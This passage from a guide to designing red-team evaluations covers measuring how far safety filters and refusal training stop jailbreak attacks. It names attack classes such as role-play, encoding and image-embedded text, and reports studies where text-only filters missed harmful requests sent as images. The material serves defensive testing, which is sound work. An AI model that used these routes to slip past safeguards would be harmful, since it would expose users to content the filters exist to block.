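The filters will probably block a smaller share of normal traffic than of these lookalikes, so the company would need a sample of real conversations to measure over-refusal in everyday use.

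### Choosing the attacks

The company chooses five classes of attack: rewording, encoding, role-play, splitting a request into fragments, and putting the text in an image. The first four come from the four families in MLCommons' classification. The company picks one method for each class, adjusts it on separate development seeds, and then freezes it. The results will apply to those five methods and may not hold for others in the same classes.

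The image attack tests whether the filters receive everything that the model does. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 harmful requests as ordinary text and as text in an image. Two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of the ordinary text requests but none of the images. A filter that could process images blocked 99 in each form. Without a filter, one model answered 60% of the image requests. The text-only filters made almost no difference to that rate, while the image-capable filter cut it to 2%.

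Harmless seeds should go through the same attacks. Zhang and colleagues also put 200 harmless requests into images, and the text-only filters blocked none of those either. The test software had removed each image before calling the filters, so they never judged the images. A filter can also have the opposite problem and block a disguise whatever it contains. The table shows how the company would interpret three possible results for one attack.

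| Harmful seeds blocked | Harmless seeds blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | The filter doesn't receive the text or can't read it |
| 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 | The filter reacts to the disguise |
| 190 of 200 | 6 of 200 | The filter recognises the harm |

The second and third filters would look equally good in a suite with only harmful seeds. The model's answers to the disguised harmless seeds also show whether it can read the disguise, as with the quiz company's chatbot.

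The company will report the success rate of each attack and the share of seeds on which at least one attack works. These can differ widely. In one test in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the best of three attack templates worked on 24% of prompts, while at least one of the three worked on 48%. Some of that gain may come from making three attempts instead of one, so the company will also compare the results of trying each of its five attacks once with those of trying the best attack five times.

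### Naming the configurations

The company tests three configurations, all with the same system prompt.

| Configuration | Refusal training | Filters | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | No | Log only | Whether the model can answer once the attack has altered the request |
| Filters off | Yes | Log only | What refusal training stops |
| Protected | Yes | Block | What an attacker gets from the product |

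"Log only" means the filters check each text and record a verdict but block nothing. The log shows which filter would have stopped each successful attack, so the company doesn't need separate configurations for the input and output filters. The company still has to test the protected product, because the log wouldn't show a fault like the one in Anthropic's bug bounty, where users kept receiving text after the classifier had flagged it.

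The filters must receive exactly what the attacker sent. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of a protected system's refusals came from the filter rather than the model. With encoded attacks, the filter's share was 41% to 45%. When the test software gave the filter the plain request behind the attack, which no real filter would have, its share rose to 99% and the attack success rate fell from 25–48% to 1%.

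This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues started from software that stored only one version of each prompt, so it couldn't distinguish the attacker's message from the original request. They found the same gap in four other published test programs. The company therefore stores the seed and the text sent to each layer in separate fields.

### Setting the number of attempts

Each prompt gets five attempts, each in a new conversation. Plain seeds get five too, so that the attacks have a fair baseline.

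Five attempts per prompt is a compromise between precision and running costs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. In an example with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, five attempts would reduce it to about 8.4 points, and no number of attempts would reduce it below 6.6. Detecting smaller differences would require more questions, because extra attempts can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

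The company keeps the product's normal sampling settings. Setting the temperature to zero would make replies more repeatable, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. An attack that normally works 30% of the time might never work at temperature zero, and one that works 70% of the time might always work, so the results would not reflect the product people use.

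The company also alternates between configurations throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues found that results could drift by up to 10 points between collection periods. If the company tested the unprotected configurations in March and the protected one in April, it could mistake that drift for an effect of the filters.

### The size and what to cut

The full suite needs

(200 harmful + 200 harmless seeds) × (no attack + 5 attacks) × 3 configurations × 5 attempts = 36,000 trials

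If that is too many, the company should first cut the attempts on harmless seeds from five per seed to one. These seeds are used to measure over-refusal and to check whether the model can read each disguise, and one attempt on each of the 200 is enough for a reasonable estimate. This removes 14,400 trials and leaves 21,600.

The next cut is to make only one attempt at each harmful seed on the helpful-only model, which leaves 16,800. Reducing the remaining harmful trials from five attempts to three brings the total to 12,000, a third of the original. The suite still includes every seed, attack and configuration.

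Seeds should be the last thing cut. Halving their number would also halve the number of trials, but it would widen a margin of error of 6.8 points to about 9.6. Dropping the harmless seeds would be worse, because the company couldn't test half of its claim.

### Keeping some seeds hidden

The filter developers will want to read the successful attacks and fix what went wrong. If they see every transcript, the next version may do well on these 200 seeds without being any better on others. The company therefore shows them transcripts for 150 harmful seeds and keeps the other 50 hidden, along with their harmless counterparts. All 200 still count towards the overall result.

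When the company tests the next version, it compares the two groups. A much higher success rate on the hidden seeds would suggest that the builders had fitted the filters to the visible ones. But 50 seeds give only a rough check, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 8 points if the true rate were 7% in both groups. The company has to replace any hidden seed that the builders have seen.

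### The trial record

Every trial is recorded as one row in a data file, whether the attack succeeds or fails. The table below shows two such rows as columns. They have the same seed and attack but different configurations, and the example uses pancakes as a placeholder for the harmful content.

| Field | Successful attack | Failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 07312 | 07313 |
| Seed | H-041, version 2, harmful | H-041, version 2, harmful |
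| Attack | Role-play, version 3 | Role-play, version 3 |
| Configuration | Filters off | Protected |
| Versions | Model 2.1, system prompt 14, input filter 6, output filter 9 | Model 2.1, system prompt 14, input filter 6, output filter 9 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, limit 2,000 tokens, no tools | Temperature 1.0, limit 2,000 tokens, no tools |
| Attempt and time | 1 of 5, 3 March, 10:14 | 1 of 5, 3 March, 10:15 |
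| Text sent | [Role-play request for a pancake recipe] | [Role-play request for a pancake recipe] |
| Text the input filter received | Same as text sent | Same as text sent |
| Input filter | Would have passed | Passed |
| Model's full response | "Whisk two eggs into 200 g of flour, add 400 ml of milk and fry." | "Mix 200 g of flour, two eggs and 400 ml of milk, then fry." |
| Output filter | Would have blocked | Blocked |
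| Text the user received | The full response | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Layer that stopped the attack | None | Output filter |
| Judge's score for the model's response | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Judge's score for the text received | 0.875 | 0 |
| Human label | Success | Failure |
| Exclusion | None | None |

In the failed attack, the model produced the recipe, and only the output filter kept it from the user. If the company had saved only the apology, it might have credited the refusal training with stopping the attack. The field that records what stopped an attack also needs values for a refusal by the model, an irrelevant answer and an empty reply.

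The file should also include the judge's version and a list of the replies it scored. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two judges can be compared fairly only on the same saved replies. Some of their experiments came from a thesis that didn't fully specify which replies each judge had received.

People can't label all 36,000 replies, so the company samples 50 from each of the 18 combinations of attack and configuration for harmful seeds, 900 in total. Where there are enough successes, half of each sample is replies the judge marked as successes and half is replies it marked as failures. At a success rate of 7%, a random sample of 50 would contain only three or four successes, too few to show how often the judge misses them. The company then weights the two halves by their real shares to estimate the judge's error rates, and corrects the results if the errors differ much between configurations.

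### Fixing the analysis before the run

Before the first trial, the company saves a timestamped plan that sets out:

- the main comparison, which is role-play on the first attempt, with filters off and in the protected setting
- how it will calculate the difference and the margin of error
- the thresholds of 20 and 5 points
- the permitted exclusions, which cover only technical faults such as a timeout or the wrong model version.

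If a fault spoils one trial in a pair, the company leaves out both and reports how many pairs it lost.

With 200 harmless seeds, a one-sided 95% test supports the second threshold, "at most 5 points", only if the filters block no more than four seeds that the assistant would otherwise have answered. A company that found this too strict would need more harmless seeds, so it helps to do this arithmetic before the run.

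Few researchers seem to plan for statistical testing. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it surveyed statistically tested how success rates vary. Zhang and colleagues did register a prediction about which part of one defence benefited from seeing the plain request, and reported that their experiment refuted it.

### Comparing the two settings seed by seed

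The company now has one first attempt at each harmful seed in each setting. Role-play gives these results.

| | Succeeds when protected | Fails when protected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with filters off | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Fails with filters off | 4 | 126 | 130 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The success rate is 70/200 = 35% with filters off and 14/200 = 7% when protected, a difference of 28 points. To find the margin of error, the company gives each seed a value d, which is 1 if the attack succeeds only with filters off, −1 if it succeeds only when protected, and 0 if the result is the same in both. The average of d is (60 − 4)/200 = 0.28. Its standard error is

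SE = √[Σ(d − 0.28)² / (n(n − 1))] = √[48.32 / (200 × 199)] = 0.035

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 6.8 points. The filters therefore lower the success rate by 21 to 35 points, so the first half of the claim holds.

If the company had treated the two settings as separate samples, the margin would have been 7.5 points. Pairing helps because some seeds are easier to attack than others in both settings, and comparing each seed with itself removes that variation. Miller calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra trials. The gain is modest here because results in the two settings are only weakly correlated (about 0.2).

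Naming role-play in advance also matters because a company that tested five attacks and picked the one with the best result would have had to allow for five chances of a lucky result. A common correction uses a 99% margin for each attack, which is 9.0 points here. The reduction could then be as small as 19 points, and the same data would narrowly fail to support the claim.

McNemar's exact test uses only the 64 seeds whose result changed. If the filters had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 60 to 4 would occur less than once in a trillion tests. This rules out chance as an explanation for the overall drop, but it doesn't show whether the drop is large enough, so the company also needs the margin of error.

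### The four seeds that went the wrong way

Four attacks worked only on the protected product, which is odd because filters should only block attacks. The most likely explanation is randomness in the model's replies. An attack that works half the time and always gets past the filters has a one-in-four chance of failing on its first attempt with filters off and succeeding on its first attempt with them on. The judge could also have made a mistake in either setting.

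A worse possibility is that the protection helps the attack. For example, an input filter that removes odd characters might repair a request that the model would otherwise have failed to understand. The company should read all eight replies and look at the other four attempts on each seed. If an attack succeeds in two or three of five attempts in both settings, chance is a good explanation. If it never succeeds with filters off but nearly always succeeds with them on, the company has probably found a fault that the overall rates of 35% and 7% would not show.

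The 60 seeds also need care. If the filters blocked 120 of the 200 role-play attacks, at least half of the blocked attacks had also failed with the filters off. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their figures break down a system's refusals, not the harm it prevents.

### Why five attempts are not five seeds

Repeated attempts on one seed are not independent, just like the repeated replies to AdvBench prompts. With five attempts on each of 200 seeds, role-play has 1,000 trials on the protected product. If 70 succeed, again 7%, treating all 1,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 1.6 points. But if the attack works every time on 14 seeds and never on the other 186, the correct margin is 3.5 points, the same as for 200 trials.

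The remedy is to average the attempts for each seed first and treat the 200 averages as the data. The formula for the paired comparison still works, but d can now be a fraction. If an attack succeeds on four of five attempts with filters off and one of five when protected, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Treating related results as independent can seriously understate the standard error. When Miller grouped related questions in a reading test, the standard error was about three times as large as it was under the assumption of independence. Results from different attacks on the same seed are also related, so the company groups by seed whenever it combines attacks. NIST describes a more flexible method, generalised linear mixed models, which can include the effects of seeds and attacks and often gives more precise estimates. For one attack in two settings, the simple average is enough.

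### A checklist for the report

Feffer and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The table applies some of these questions to the company's suite.

| Stage | Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What exactly is under test, and with which safeguards? | Model 2.1 in three named configurations |
| Before | Which risks, and how much is acceptable? | Ten hazard categories, with thresholds of 20 and 5 points |
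| Before | Can others reproduce the exercise? | Yes, with access to the stored prompts, versions and settings |
| Before | Who is on the team, and what might they miss? | Eight people, two from outside; all the seeds are in English |
| During | Do the testers' resources match an attacker's? | No; real attackers can adapt and make more than five attempts |
| During | Which automated tools do they use? | Attack software and a judge, with both versions recorded |
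| After | Who sees the results, and what stays private? | The public sees rates and coded trials; the prompts and full responses stay private |
| After | What did the exercise cost? | 36,000 trials, staff hours and the computing bill |
| After | Who fixes the problems, and who checks? | The filter team fixes them; the testers rerun the suite with the hidden seeds |

The list is useful partly because the company admits gaps in several of its answers. Feffer and colleagues recommend naming any important risks that the testers knowingly left out, so the company should say that it didn't test other languages, long conversations or attackers who adapt. In the six exercises they studied, no team reported the full financial cost, and only three teams published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. All six teams found problems, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the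 model.

The list doesn't ask how many attempts each goal received or how often the judge was wrong. The company should add both.

### Guidance from standards bodies

Official guidance so far covers only parts of this design. The *Best Practice* document, which government bodies from ten Network members completed in July 2026, covers automated tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards. Much of its advice still applies, such as checking automated judges against human judges on a representative sample and recording every change to the test, with its reason and effect.

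NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In July, NIST released draft templates for public documents about AI systems. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft that defines terms for attacks and defences, with a focus on agents. The company could use these terms to name its attack classes so that other testers would recognise them. NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 18 December.

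The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are working on a document about red teaming. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to cover definitions, the choice of risks and attacks, and how to plan and carry out a test. The project began in April 2025, and the German standards institute DIN still lists it under a planned document number. Part 2 of the same series, a general overview, is already available and supports repeatable tests with standardised records. A proposed Part 8 would cover text-based generative systems, including how to interpret and document test results.
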